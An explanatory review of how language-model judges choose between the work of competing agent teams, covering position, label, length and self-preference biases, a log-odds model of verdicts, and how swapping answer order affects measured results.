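# How language-model judges choose between competing agent teams: order, length, style and self-preference

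## How a language model chooses between two teams of agents

Large language models (LLMs) now grade much of the output of other language models. A developer who wants to know which of two systems works better can ask people, who are slow and expensive, or can show both outputs to another model, called the judge, and ask it to choose. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of the question: pointwise, where the judge scores one item alone; pairwise, where it picks the better of two; and listwise, where it ranks a whole set. A judge's answers can conflict. It can give one item a 5 and another a 4, yet pick the second when it sees them side by side. It can also prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z.

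Pairwise comparison gets harder when each item is the work of a team. An agent is a language model that acts as well as writes: it searches the web, edits files, runs programs and reads what comes back. A team is two or more model instances working on one task, whether they talk to each other or only pool their answers. Suppose an engineer asks two teams why a website crashes every night. Team A consists of three agents that argue until they agree. Team B has one agent that plans, one that reads the server logs and one that checks the conclusion. Each team leaves behind a record of its work and a diagnosis. The judge receives the engineer's question, team A's record and team B's record, and it answers "A", "B" or "tie". A minimal prompt for the job could read:

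> Two teams of AI agents worked separately on the problem below. Read the problem and both records, then decide which team did the better work. Look for a correct diagnosis, sound evidence and a usable fix. Give your reasons in a few sentences and finish with A, B or tie.
>
> Problem: *text of the question*
>
> Record of team A: *text*
>
> Record of team B: *text*

Prompts in real use are longer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) use a prompt for comparing two chatbots that lists six criteria, including accuracy, depth and creativity. They instruct the judge to give a short explanation before its verdict and not to let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names influence it. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses such verdicts to pick among candidate solutions. It lets the judge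 declare a tie by returning "no preference", because both candidates may be right, or both wrong, and forcing a choice between them would only add noise.

### What the judge reads and what the verdict is for

The word "record" covers three quite different kinds of material.

- Final answers: only the text that each team hands over at the end.
- Transcripts: the full written record of each team's discussion, including proposals, objections and changes of mind.
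- Trajectories: the messages, tool calls and results that agents produce during the task, such as a search, an edit to a file or the output of a test.

A final answer gives the judge little besides the team's conclusion and its wording. A transcript can be many times longer and shows how the team reached its conclusion, but it also includes a lot of talk that has no bearing on whether the conclusion is right. A trajectory can contain hard evidence, such as a failed test, that doesn't depend on how the agents describe it. Most research on judges' biases has used single final answers by single models. *AgentLens* (2026) puts the trajectories of two coding agents into one prompt, in both orders, but each agent works alone rather than in a team.

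Which errors matter also depends on how the verdicts are used. An evaluator ranking systems turns hundreds of verdicts into win rates or ratings. Random errors largely cancel out in these totals, but a consistent bias towards one kind of text does not. Someone who wants the best available answer to one problem may rely on a handful of verdicts, so a single error can discard the correct solution. A developer can also use the verdict as a reward in training, which strengthens whatever behaviour won the comparison. If the judge favours long transcripts, training would push the team to write them. This follows from how reward-based training works, but the size of the effect for teams is an empirical question.

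### Two systems that put discussions before a judge

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *Auto-Arena*, a ranking system run entirely by language models. An examiner model writes questions in eight categories, from creative writing to mathematics. Two candidate models then debate each question over three rounds. In the first round, candidate A answers, candidate B criticises the answer and asks a follow-up question to expose a weakness, and A responds. The candidates swap roles in the second round and cross-examine each other in the third. Five judge models read the whole debate and vote for A, B or a tie. They then read one another's reasons and vote again, and the majority decides. The system picks the judges from the top of the current ranking and excludes any model from the same family as either candidate.

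Each pair of candidates meets in 40 debates. The resulting ranking of nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.917 with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between anonymous chatbots. (Spearman correlation measures how well two rank orders agree, with 1 for a perfect match.) The correlation fell to 0.867 when the judges read only the candidates' initial answers, and to 0.883 when they read the debate but did not discuss it with each other. Zhao and colleagues conclude that debate makes gaps in ability more visible. That may well be true, but nine models are weak evidence, because with so few, a drop from 0.917 to 0.867 is equivalent to about three pairs of neighbours trading places. A larger ranking of fifteen models reached 0.921. Even if a ranking is good, the individual verdicts behind it may be unreliable, because errors can cancel out over 40 debates.

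Auto-Arena has several safeguards against bias. A random draw decides which candidate is A, who speaks first and last. The system cuts off any turn that exceeds its word limit, usually 300 words, and the prompt tells the judges to choose the shorter answer when the candidates perform equally well. The random draw spreads the advantage of a position over many debates, but it cannot remove that advantage from any one debate. Because the candidates' turns are interleaved in a single record, nobody can reverse the order without running the debate again. Teams that work separately leave separate records, which an evaluator can show in either order.

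Auto-Arena's candidates are single models, whereas Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, built a team of agents called Agent4Debate for formal debates in Chinese. A Searcher collects material, an Analyzer outlines the argument, a Writer drafts the speech, and a Reviewer sends the draft back with corrections until it meets the required standard. Each side gives a constructive speech, a rebuttal and a summary. Zhang and colleagues staged 200 debates on 66 motions among ten experienced human debaters, two simpler baseline systems and versions of Agent4Debate running on seven different models. The judge receives only the speeches, not the drafts or the Reviewer's objections, so it compares final outputs rather than transcripts of the team's work.

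Debatrix, an automatic scorer running on GPT-4o-mini, and a panel of three people with years of experience judging debates assessed every debate. Debatrix rated each side's sources, language and argument before giving an overall result. It and the panel disagreed most about the human debaters. The panel's votes put the humans fourth of ten entrants, whereas Debatrix's ratings put them ninth according to the paper's table, or eighth according to its text. In 30 debates between a human and the team, Debatrix gave the team an average of 2.58 points out of 3, and the panel gave it 1.78. Debatrix agreed with the human judges 56% of the time over all debates, and 66% when no human debater took part. The human judges agreed with one another about 73% of the time. These rates count ties as agreement, which raises them all somewhat.

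One explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that the humans spoke aloud, and the speech-recognition transcripts included verbal tics and recognition errors. People also rarely cite sources when they speak. Debatrix scores language and sources directly, while experienced debate judges look first at reasoning and rebuttal. It is hard to say from this whether Debatrix was wrong. A clumsy transcript might reflect a flaw in the debater's work or only in the record of it, and Debatrix may have applied criteria that the human judges did not share. Making progress on this question requires splitting the verdict into parts.

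### A simple model of the verdict

The usual starting point is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every item a strength, and the log-odds that one item beats another equal the first item's strength minus the second's (*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, 2025). Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, 1 means a 73% chance of winning and 2 means 88%.

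A judge with biases needs extra terms. For a comparison between X and Y:

**log-odds of choosing X = d ± b + c × (length of X − length of Y) + s × (own share of X − own share of Y)**

- *d* is the difference in quality, positive when X is better.
- *b* is the pull of the first slot. It counts as plus *b* when X comes first and as minus *b* when X comes second. A judge that leans towards the second slot has a negative *b*.
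- *c* is the value that the judge places on extra length beyond anything the length contributes to quality.
- *s* is self-preference. The own share is 1 when the judge's own model or model family wrote the item and 0 when it did not. For a team that mixes models, a fraction could stand in.

A judge's preference for headings, bullet points or a confident tone would add another term of the same form as the length term. Several research groups use versions of this equation. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, combine quality, position and each judge's affinity for particular models. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, combine quality and position with visible features of the text, such as how elaborate it is. *DIAL* (2026) gives each judge its own value of *b* and traces the idea to work by Davidson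 and Beaver in 1977.

A judge's bias toward the first slot can decide the result when two teams are close in quality, but it has little effect when one is clearly better. Suppose the judge has *b* = 0.5 and no other bias. If team X is slightly better than team Y, with *d* = 0.3, X wins 69% of the time from the first slot and 45% from the second, so the order decides which team the judge usually picks. If X is far better, with *d* = 3, it wins 97% of the time from the first slot and 92% from the second.

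The equation also shows why some designs avoid a bias. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 both to write all the answers and to judge them. It argues that self-preference cannot favour either candidate when the judge's own model wrote both, and in the equation the two own shares do cancel. The cancellation is less certain with teams, because the judge's model might write the final report in one team and only check the arithmetic in the other.

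Noise is the part of a verdict that changes when nothing relevant has changed. Xu and colleagues note that judges return inconsistent verdicts when an evaluator reruns the same comparison or rewords the prompt. In the model, noise is why *d* = 0.3 yields a 57% chance of winning rather than a certainty. Bias pushes verdicts in the same direction every time. Repetition averages out noise but not bias, so according to Katoch and colleagues, more comparisons produce a narrower interval around the wrong value.

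A judge that strongly favours the first slot is easy to mistake for a noisy one, because it contradicts itself whenever the order changes. In *OSCAR* (2026), when the position effect rises from 0 to 4 and the analyst leaves it out of the equation, the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality falls from 1 to 0.08. With a position term in the equation, the sensitivity stays at 1. An analyst who omitted that term could therefore discard a good judge as too noisy.

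Taste is harder to separate from bias. Some people want a full account of how a team reached its diagnosis, others want two sentences, and neither group is mistaken. A preference is a bias when it departs from what the evaluator set out to measure. No sensible evaluator wants being shown first to matter, so a position effect is always a bias. Whether a length preference is a bias depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Auto-Arena instructs its judges to favour the shorter answer in a close contest, so a negative *c* is part of the specification there, though it would be a fault in an evaluation meant to ignore length.

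If a judge regularly chooses longer records, an analyst cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether those records are better or the judge favors length itself. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons cannot show which explanation is true if every item has its own unknown quality. Raising each item's quality by a constant times its length, and lowering the length coefficient *c* by the same constant, leaves every predicted probability unchanged. They checked 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, and every value of the coefficient fitted equally well. The same algebra applies to self-preference when there is only one judge, because authorship, like length, is a fixed property of the item. The effect of position can be separated from quality, because an evaluator can show the same two items in both orders.

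Finally, the plus signs in the equation assume that the pull of the first slot is equally strong for short answers and long transcripts, and that an extra page has the same effect on the judge whoever wrote it. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, a judge might lose track of the first record while reading a very long second one, in which case *b* would depend on length. The equation also treats quality as a single number, which Katoch and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification, and it leaves out ties, which analysts usually either drop or count as half a win.

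### Where the right answer comes from

If an evaluator cannot detect a judge's bias from its verdicts alone, they need an answer to "which team is better?" that does not come from the judge. This answer is usually called a gold label, and there are three ways to get one.

Some tasks have answers that can be checked, such as a sum or a program with tests. If team A's answer is right and team B's is wrong, the label is A. This is the most reliable kind of label, but it applies to the fewest tasks, and a business plan or a policy memo may have no answer to check. It also can't separate two teams that are both right or both wrong, and those are often the close contests in which bias can most easily change the verdict. Finally, it gives a lucky guess as much credit as a careful derivation, which matters a great deal if the judge is supposed to compare discussions as well as conclusions.

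Human preference can be used to judge nearly any task, but people disagree. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, two human experts chose the same winner in 81% of the comparisons where neither called a tie. When ties were included, they gave the same verdict in 63%, compared with 33% for random votes. When an expert's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's reasoning. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The study does not show whether the reasoning raised points the experts had missed or persuaded them because it was fluent. People also have preferences about length. *Play Favorites* (2025), which estimates self-preference by comparing a judge's scores with human scores, adds a length term for each judge because the judge and the human reference may differ in how much they favor length.

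The remaining method is to create pairs in which the better record is known in advance. An experimenter copies a good record and damages the copy by deleting a step, adding a false claim or padding it with repetition. The undamaged version is better by construction. This makes labels easy to produce and gives precise control over what differs within the pair, but the pairs are less realistic. They test only the faults the experimenter thought of. An edit can also leave visible traces that the judge reacts to instead of the error, and some damage does no real harm. Xu and colleagues avoid editing by assembling answers from a bank of true and false statements. They measure quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones, and they add wordy clauses without content to about half the answers, regardless of quality.

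A similar test uses pairs whose correct verdict is a tie. *Judging the Judges* (2026) defines a bias score on such pairs as the rate at which the judge picks the answer with the feature being tested, such as greater length, minus the rate at which it picks the other. A score of 0 means no lean, and 1 means the judge always picks the answer with that feature. The score's usefulness depends on how carefully the pairs are constructed. In that data set, the answer with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, always came first. Unless the judge also sees the pairs in reverse order, a preference for the first answer would look like a preference for markdown.

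### The first systematic measurements

The study of these biases goes back largely to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, and collected answers from six models. They gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 human experts, most of them graduate students, and then tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 as judges.

The test for position bias used 80 pairs of very similar answers, which GPT-3.5 produced by answering each opening question twice. Every pair was shown in both orders.

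| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The imbalance between the other two columns shows bias, because a merely noisy judge would favour the second answer about as often as the first. The low figures in the first column do not establish bias by themselves, since noise would also make a judge contradict itself on near-identical answers. Part of Claude-v1's bias came from the assistants' names rather than their positions. When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2% and it favoured the second answer more often than the first. The warnings in the prompt had little effect, since GPT-4's consistency fell only to 62.5% with a shorter prompt that omitted both the warnings and the request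 for an explanation.

The effect shrank as the gap in quality between the answers grew, much as the log-odds model predicts. GPT-4 was consistent on 67.5% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with the roughly equal Claude-v1, and on 98.8% when it compared GPT-3.5 with the far weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency also varied with the subject, from 36% on humanities questions to 86% on mathematics and coding. Quality gaps may be smaller in the humanities, or *b* may be larger there, but these figures cannot show which.

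To test for verbosity bias, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list items without adding information, and put the reworded items before the originals. A list of five items became a list of ten in which every point appeared twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%, or 2 of the 23. All three correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical. The sample is tiny and the padding crude, so GPT-4's good result shows little more than an ability to spot plain repetition.

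Zheng and colleagues tested for self-preference, which they call self-enhancement bias, by comparing each model's win rate under different judges with its win rate under human voters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a win rate 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers drew no conclusion about self-preference because they had little data and knew of no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

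The researchers still viewed language-model judges favourably overall. Excluding ties and contradictory verdicts, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. Agreement was about 70% when the models being compared were similar in strength and close to 100% when they were far apart. The researchers also found that GPT-4 could confuse one assistant's earlier answer with the other's when they split a two-turn conversation over two prompts. Showing both complete conversations in a single prompt greatly reduced the problem, though a team's discussion can have dozens of turns.

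Newer systems have replaced every model in this study, so its percentages are out of date, but the lean towards the first slot persists. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), three judges picked the first answer in 61 to 66% of comparisons. In the log-odds model, those rates correspond to a *b* of at least 0.45 to 0.66, which is enough to reverse the usual verdict between two closely matched teams.

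## Position bias and what swapping the order removes

The simplest test for an order effect is to run the judge twice, swapping the order the second time. Suppose teams X and Y have each diagnosed a nightly crash. An engineer shows the judge X's diagnosis as "A" and Y's as "B", then swaps them in a new session. If the judge picks X both times, the order didn't change the verdict. If it answers "A" both times, its verdicts contradict each other, because "A" was X in the first session and Y in the second.

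Zheng and colleagues counted such contradictions in 2023. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at their causes in *Judging the Judges*, which shares its main title with the 2026 paper on tied pairs but is a separate work. They use three measures:

- Position consistency, or swap consistency, is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same item in both orders.
- Preference fairness shows which slot benefits when the judge contradicts itself. It runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first slot, to 1, for a judge that always picks the second.
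- Repetition stability is the share of the judge's most frequent answer when it receives the same prompt several times, averaged over all prompts.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs without the option of a tie. It picks the same item in both orders on 65 pairs, the first slot both times on 30 and the second slot both times on 5. Its swap consistency is 65%. To measure preference fairness, Shi and colleagues multiply the 30 and the 5 by their shares of the 35 contradictions and subtract one product from the other. This gives 5 × 5/35 − 30 × 30/35 = −25, which they rescale to −0.25. The result before rescaling always equals the difference between the counts, here 5 − 30, so the multiplication is unnecessary. A score of 0 therefore means only that the two kinds of contradiction are equally common. A judge with 20 of each would score 0, even though its verdict changed on 40 pairs.

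Shi and colleagues measured repetition stability by repeating each prompt three times. A judge that chose by tossing a fair coin would give its more frequent answer 75% of the time on average, so 75% is the baseline. They ran the repeats at a temperature of 1, which adds a good deal of randomness to the model's choice of words. (At 0 a model gives nearly the same answer every time.) The capable judges were stable enough for Shi and colleagues to rule out chance as the explanation for the judges' position bias.

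### Contradictions that come from noise

A judge with no position bias at all will still contradict itself on close pairs. If two teams have found the same fault and explained it equally well, an unbiased judge that must choose between them is in effect tossing a coin, and two tosses disagree half the time. In the log-odds model, where *d* is the difference in quality and *b* the pull of the first slot, the expected share of contradictory pairs is:

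**(e^b + e^−b) / (e^b + e^−b + e^d + e^−d)**

With *b* = 0, the share is 50% at *d* = 0, 47% at *d* = 0.5 and 21% at *d* = 2. A judge that may declare a tie can contradict itself more often. If it picks X, Y and "tie" with equal probability, its two verdicts match a third of the time. Swap consistency is therefore not comparable between prompts that force a choice and prompts that allow ties.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tests three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of the pairs, Qwen-3-4B-Instruct on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%. Independent noise alone would make an unbiased judge inconsistent on at most 50% of pairs with two possible verdicts, or 67% with three, so order must have influenced Llama's verdicts. The other two models' rates could reflect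 order bias, many close pairs, or both.

The direction of the contradictions can show whether they come from position bias or noise. In the log-odds model without ties, the number of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot twice, divided by the number on which it picks the second slot twice, equals e^(2b) on average. This ratio does not depend on quality. It is near 1 for a noisy but unbiased judge and about 7 for a judge with *b* = 1.

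An evaluator can also tell them apart by repeating the prompt without swapping the order. Suppose a judge is strongly biased (*b* = 2.35) and X is slightly better (*d* = 0.5). If the evaluator runs the same prompt twice, the two verdicts disagree 10% of the time when X is first and 23% of the time when X is second. If the evaluator reverses the order for the second run, they disagree 82% of the time. An evaluator who only repeated the prompt would therefore think this judge was reliable.

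In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated prompts, yet they had among the strongest position biases. The researchers ran every model at temperature 0, so high agreement on identical prompts was to be expected and is weak evidence of how the judges would handle a reworded one.

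### How strongly judges lean

Norman and colleagues had models from nine providers judge pairs of answers to MT-Bench questions, with each pair shown in both orders. The newest model was released in March 2026. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the answer shown first won. Bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A value of 0.192 means the answer shown first won either 69% or 31% of the time, since the measure ignores direction. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094.

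An evaluator can't infer a judge's position bias from its price or maker. Norman and colleagues conclude that frontier and reasoning models show less of this bias than small, cheap ones, but their table fits that pattern only loosely. GPT-5.4-mini, at 0.013, showed far less bias than the full GPT-5.4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash are near opposite ends of the range, though they come from the same family. Before the tests, the researchers predicted that three reasoning models would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

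A judge can also score low because its biases cancel. If it favours the first slot on mathematics and the second on essays, it may pick the first slot close to 50% of the time overall. This is a realistic worry because Shi and colleagues found that the direction of the bias often changed when they gave the same judge a different task.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict went to the first response on 21 of 29 questions, which would be unlikely if each slot had an equal chance (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini's went to the first response on 17 of 29, which is well within chance. The paper also finds a significant lean on 24 of the 29 questions for both judges. A lean on one question is evidence of position bias only if the judge saw the answers in both orders, because otherwise a judge that kept picking the better answer would produce the same result.

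Shi and colleagues ran the largest study of what makes position bias stronger or weaker, testing 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families in over 150,000 evaluations. On MT-Bench, the judges compared answers from 30 models with answers from one fixed baseline model, Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a set of software development tasks, they compared ten models' work with human work. Shi and colleagues then used regression to see which features of a comparison predicted swap consistency and preference fairness. The quality gap between the answers had a strong effect, while the length of the question, answers and prompt had a weak one. Judges contradicted themselves more often after a swap when the two answers were closer in quality.

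The finding about quality is plausible, but part of it follows automatically from how Shi and colleagues measure the quality gap. They define the gap as the distance between 50% and a model's win rate against the baseline, as scored by the same judge, and they count a contradictory pair as half a win. A judge that contradicts itself on every pair therefore produces a gap of zero, however different the answers are, and the gap can never exceed half the swap consistency. Comparisons between models whose difference in strength is known beforehand provide better evidence. In the earlier test, for example, GPT-4 became almost perfectly consistent when one of the models was far weaker.

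Shi and colleagues also found that two judges with similar swap consistency often disagreed about individual pairs. The pairs on which judges disagreed were also the most prone to position bias, so an evaluator could use such disagreement to find the comparisons that most need rechecking.

### Order effects in proposals by agent systems

Most of these tests used short answers by single models. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the work of teams. Chen and colleagues collected over 6,000 votes from 105 computer scientists on pairs of research proposals. Fourteen language models wrote some of the proposals, and five kinds of agent system wrote the rest. One of those systems, Virtual Scientists, forms a team whose members discuss ideas before writing. The researchers gave each of eleven judges 500 comparisons in both orders and measured agreement with the experts,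 giving half credit where the experts called a tie. Results for seven of the judges appear below.

| Judge | Agreement with experts, original order | Agreement with experts, reversed order | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 66.9% | 67.2% | 92.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 65.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 69.5% | 68.4% | 88.1% |
| Kimi K2 (Thinking) | 70.2% | 70.4% | 83.8% |
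| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67.8% | 67.2% | 71.3% |
| Mistral Large | 66.0% | 66.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 60.9% | 45.0% |

The other four judges had swap consistencies between 77.8% and 86.6%, so GPT-4o was a clear outlier. Its agreement with the experts still barely changed when the order was swapped. This stability shows that the errors caused by order balance out over many pairs, but the verdict on any one pair could still depend on the order. Across the whole benchmark, the experts preferred the proposal in slot A 44.4% of the time and the one in slot B 45.0% of the time. A judge that always picked slot A would therefore agree with them about half the time in either order, even though its swap consistency would be zero.

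Consistency did not guarantee accuracy. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the same verdict in both orders far more often than DeepSeek V3.2 but agreed with the experts slightly less. A judge can be consistently wrong, for instance if it always prefers the proposal with more equations. Two experts agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, so the pairs were hard for people too, and some of the judges' contradictions are probably noise on proposals of similar merit.

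The judges in this test read finished proposals, without the messages that the Virtual Scientists agents exchanged. The swap results combine proposals by agent systems with those by single models. These results are good evidence that order matters for texts longer and more technical than a chatbot's answer, but not that it matters for transcripts of agents' conversations.

### A liking for the name "B"

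In most prompts, the first text is labelled "A" and the second "B", so a judge that picks "B" too often may be drawn to the later text, to the letter or to both. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, James Padolsey of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project reports that eight models together chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Small changes to the wording or the labels, such as using "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Response A" and "Response B", moved the preference by 5 to 10 percentage points or more. Labels with no natural order, such as "ID_123", reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points, though a noticeable preference often remained.

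So the label accounts for part of the effect. The later option had the advantage in Padolsey's tests, whereas the judges in the 2023 study mostly favoured the earlier one. Padolsey also tried telling the judge to avoid position bias. With the "(A)" and "(B)" labels, this increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 points. It had different effects with other labels, so the bias apparently still needs to be measured even when the prompt warns against it.

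To separate the two influences fully, an evaluator can cross them. Write *m* for the pull of the label "A", and consider team X in four prompts:

| Position of X | Label on X | Log-odds of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | d + b + m |
| Second | B | d − b − m |
| Second | A | d − b + m |
| First | B | d + b − m |

Comparing table rows with the same label isolates the effect of position, and comparing rows with the same position isolates the effect of the label. Averaging over the two orders cancels both effects if the labels stay with the slots, so that whichever team comes first is "A". An easy mistake is to swap the texts but let each team keep its name. The average is then *d* + *m*, and the team called "A" keeps any advantage its name gives it. This mistake is more likely with records of team discussions, because the agents may refer to their own team by name throughout the text.

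### The order of options in a rubric

For ranking, Padolsey recommends scoring each team separately, which avoids comparing two texts in a single prompt. The judge then usually works from a rubric, a list that describes what each score means. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that choosing a score from a list is a multiple-choice question, so the order of the list can also affect the judge's choice.

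One study tested six open-weight judges on four sets of texts, including stories and news summaries. It listed the scores of a five-point rubric in ten different orders. Five were rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, each moving the first score to the end, and five were rotations of the descending order. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge that ignored the order would choose each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the texts. On the news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%). GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

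Changing only the order of the rubric changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the texts. When a prompt asked for several scores at once, the order of the criteria also shifted the results. Padolsey also found that the average clarity score fell by about 3.5% when clarity came last among the criteria.

Reversing the two teams doesn't remove bias from the rubric's order, since that order is the same in both prompts. An evaluator has to vary the rubric's order as well. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that random orders worked about as well as a balanced set, and that most of the benefit came from the first three to five orders. Agreement with human scores improved mainly for judges with a strong position bias. For a judge like GPT-OSS-120B, the extra runs improve agreement little.

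### What a swap does to the result

When the judge compares a pair of texts and the labels follow the slots, *b* covers both position and name. The odds of choosing X are e^(d + b) when X comes first and e^(d − b) when it comes second. The evaluator must then combine the two verdicts into one result.

The obvious step is to average X's win rate over the two orders. If the teams are equally good, X's chance of winning is as far above 50% in the first slot as it is below 50% in the second, so the average is exactly 50%. If X is better, the average still favours X, but by too little. With *d* = 0.5, an unbiased judge would choose X 62% of the time. With *b* = 2.35, X wins 95% of the time in the first slot and 14% in the second. The average is 54%, so the bias still cuts X's lead over 50% by about two-thirds.

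Another option is to keep only the pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict twice. The odds that both verdicts go to X rather than both to Y are the product of the odds in the two orders:

**e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d)**

Keeping only the pairs where the judge gives the same verdict in both orders removes the position bias, however large it was. In the example, X wins 73% of these pairs, the same share it would win with an unbiased judge. However, the evaluator has to discard 82% of the pairs because their verdicts are contradictory.

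| Quality difference and bias | X wins from first slot | X wins from second slot | Contradictory pairs | Average of both orders | X's share of consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0, b = 2.35 | 91% | 9% | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| d = 0.5, b = 0 | 62% | 62% | 47% | 62% | 73% |
| d = 0.5, b = 2.35 | 95% | 14% | 82% | 54% | 73% |
| d = 2, b = 0 | 88% | 88% | 21% | 88% | 98% |
| d = 2, b = 2.35 | 99% | 41% | 58% | 70% | 98% |

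The last column is free of bias but is not an ordinary win rate, because requiring the same verdict in both orders squares the odds. Reporting that X "wins 73% of the time" overstates its advantage, since an unbiased judge would choose it 62% of the time. *d* is half the natural logarithm of the odds among consistent pairs.

### Choosing between the methods

Evaluators commonly show each pair once in a random order, or show it in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. A third method averages the probabilities the judge assigns to each verdict across the two orders. All three give X the same expected win rate, 54% in the example. Counting a tie as half a win is the same as averaging the two verdicts, and a random order puts X in each slot half the time. The methods shrink real differences by the same amount but differ in noise and in what they show about a single pair.

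Suppose the evaluator can make 1,000 calls to the judge, and every pair has *d* = 0.5 and *b* = 2.35. One call on each of 1,000 pairs, in random order, gives a win rate with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Two calls on each of 500 pairs, one in each order, reduce this to about 0.9 points because the swap balances the bias exactly instead of leaving the balance to chance. When *b* = 0, the two designs are equally precise on pairs like these, and the random order covers twice as many tasks. A random order is therefore a sensible choice for a ranking based on many tasks and a judge with little bias. It is a poor way to choose between two answers to one question, because the draw may decide the result and the verdict would not show that it had.

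For a single decision, it is safer to record a tie when the judge's verdict changes with the order, because this tells the evaluator that the judge could not separate the teams. But the tie doesn't show whether the teams are equally good or the judge's bias hid a real difference. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves a related point: if the people who provide labels must choose A or B, any split between the two is compatible with any number of true ties. The paper recommends swapping the order and also letting both people and judges declare ties.

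Discarding contradictory pairs causes a different problem when tasks vary, because clear cases pass the filter far more often than close ones. Imagine 100 tasks on which X is slightly better 80 times (*d* = 0.5) and far worse 20 times (*d* = −3). An unbiased judge would give X 51% of the wins. With *b* = 2.35, the average over both orders is 47%. Only about 27 pairs remain after filtering, and X wins 38% of them, because nearly half come from the 20 tasks on which X was far worse. The algebra holds for each kind of pair separately, but not for a mixture of easy and hard pairs. A report based on consistent verdicts should state how many pairs remained and whether they still resemble the full set.

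The calculation also assumes that the two verdicts are independent once *d* and *b* are fixed. If the evaluator asks for both verdicts in one conversation, the judge can see its earlier choice and may repeat it, which raises swap consistency without removing any bias.

Averaging the log-odds works better than averaging the probabilities. In the running example, the log-odds are 2.85 with X first and −1.85 with X second, and their mean is exactly 0.5. *BayesJudge* writes the log-odds in the two orders as 2θ + 2β and 2θ − 2β, where θ is quality and β is position bias, so θ and β are half the size of *d* and *b*. Adding the two expressions isolates θ, and subtracting them isolates β. Allowing ties does not affect the result, because the probability of a tie cancels out of the odds between A and B. With only one order, quality and bias cannot be separated for a given pair, however much data there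 is.

Judges usually return a verdict without exact probabilities, so *BayesJudge* estimates β gradually from many swapped pairs. Zhang, Meng and colleagues first tested it on 1,000 artificial comparisons, with one unbiased judge and one that favoured the first slot. It estimated β at 0.01 for the unbiased judge and 1.40 for the biased one (a *b* of 2.8 on the scale used here), which matched how they had set up the judges. When they gave it only one order, the estimate stayed far from the true value. These tests confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold, since the artificial data came from the equations it assumes. The method also detected a systematic order effect in GPT-4o-mini's judgements of real summaries, but its accuracy there is harder to check because nobody knows the true bias. It gives each judge a single β, which may not be enough, since Shi and colleagues found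 that the lean can change direction between tasks.

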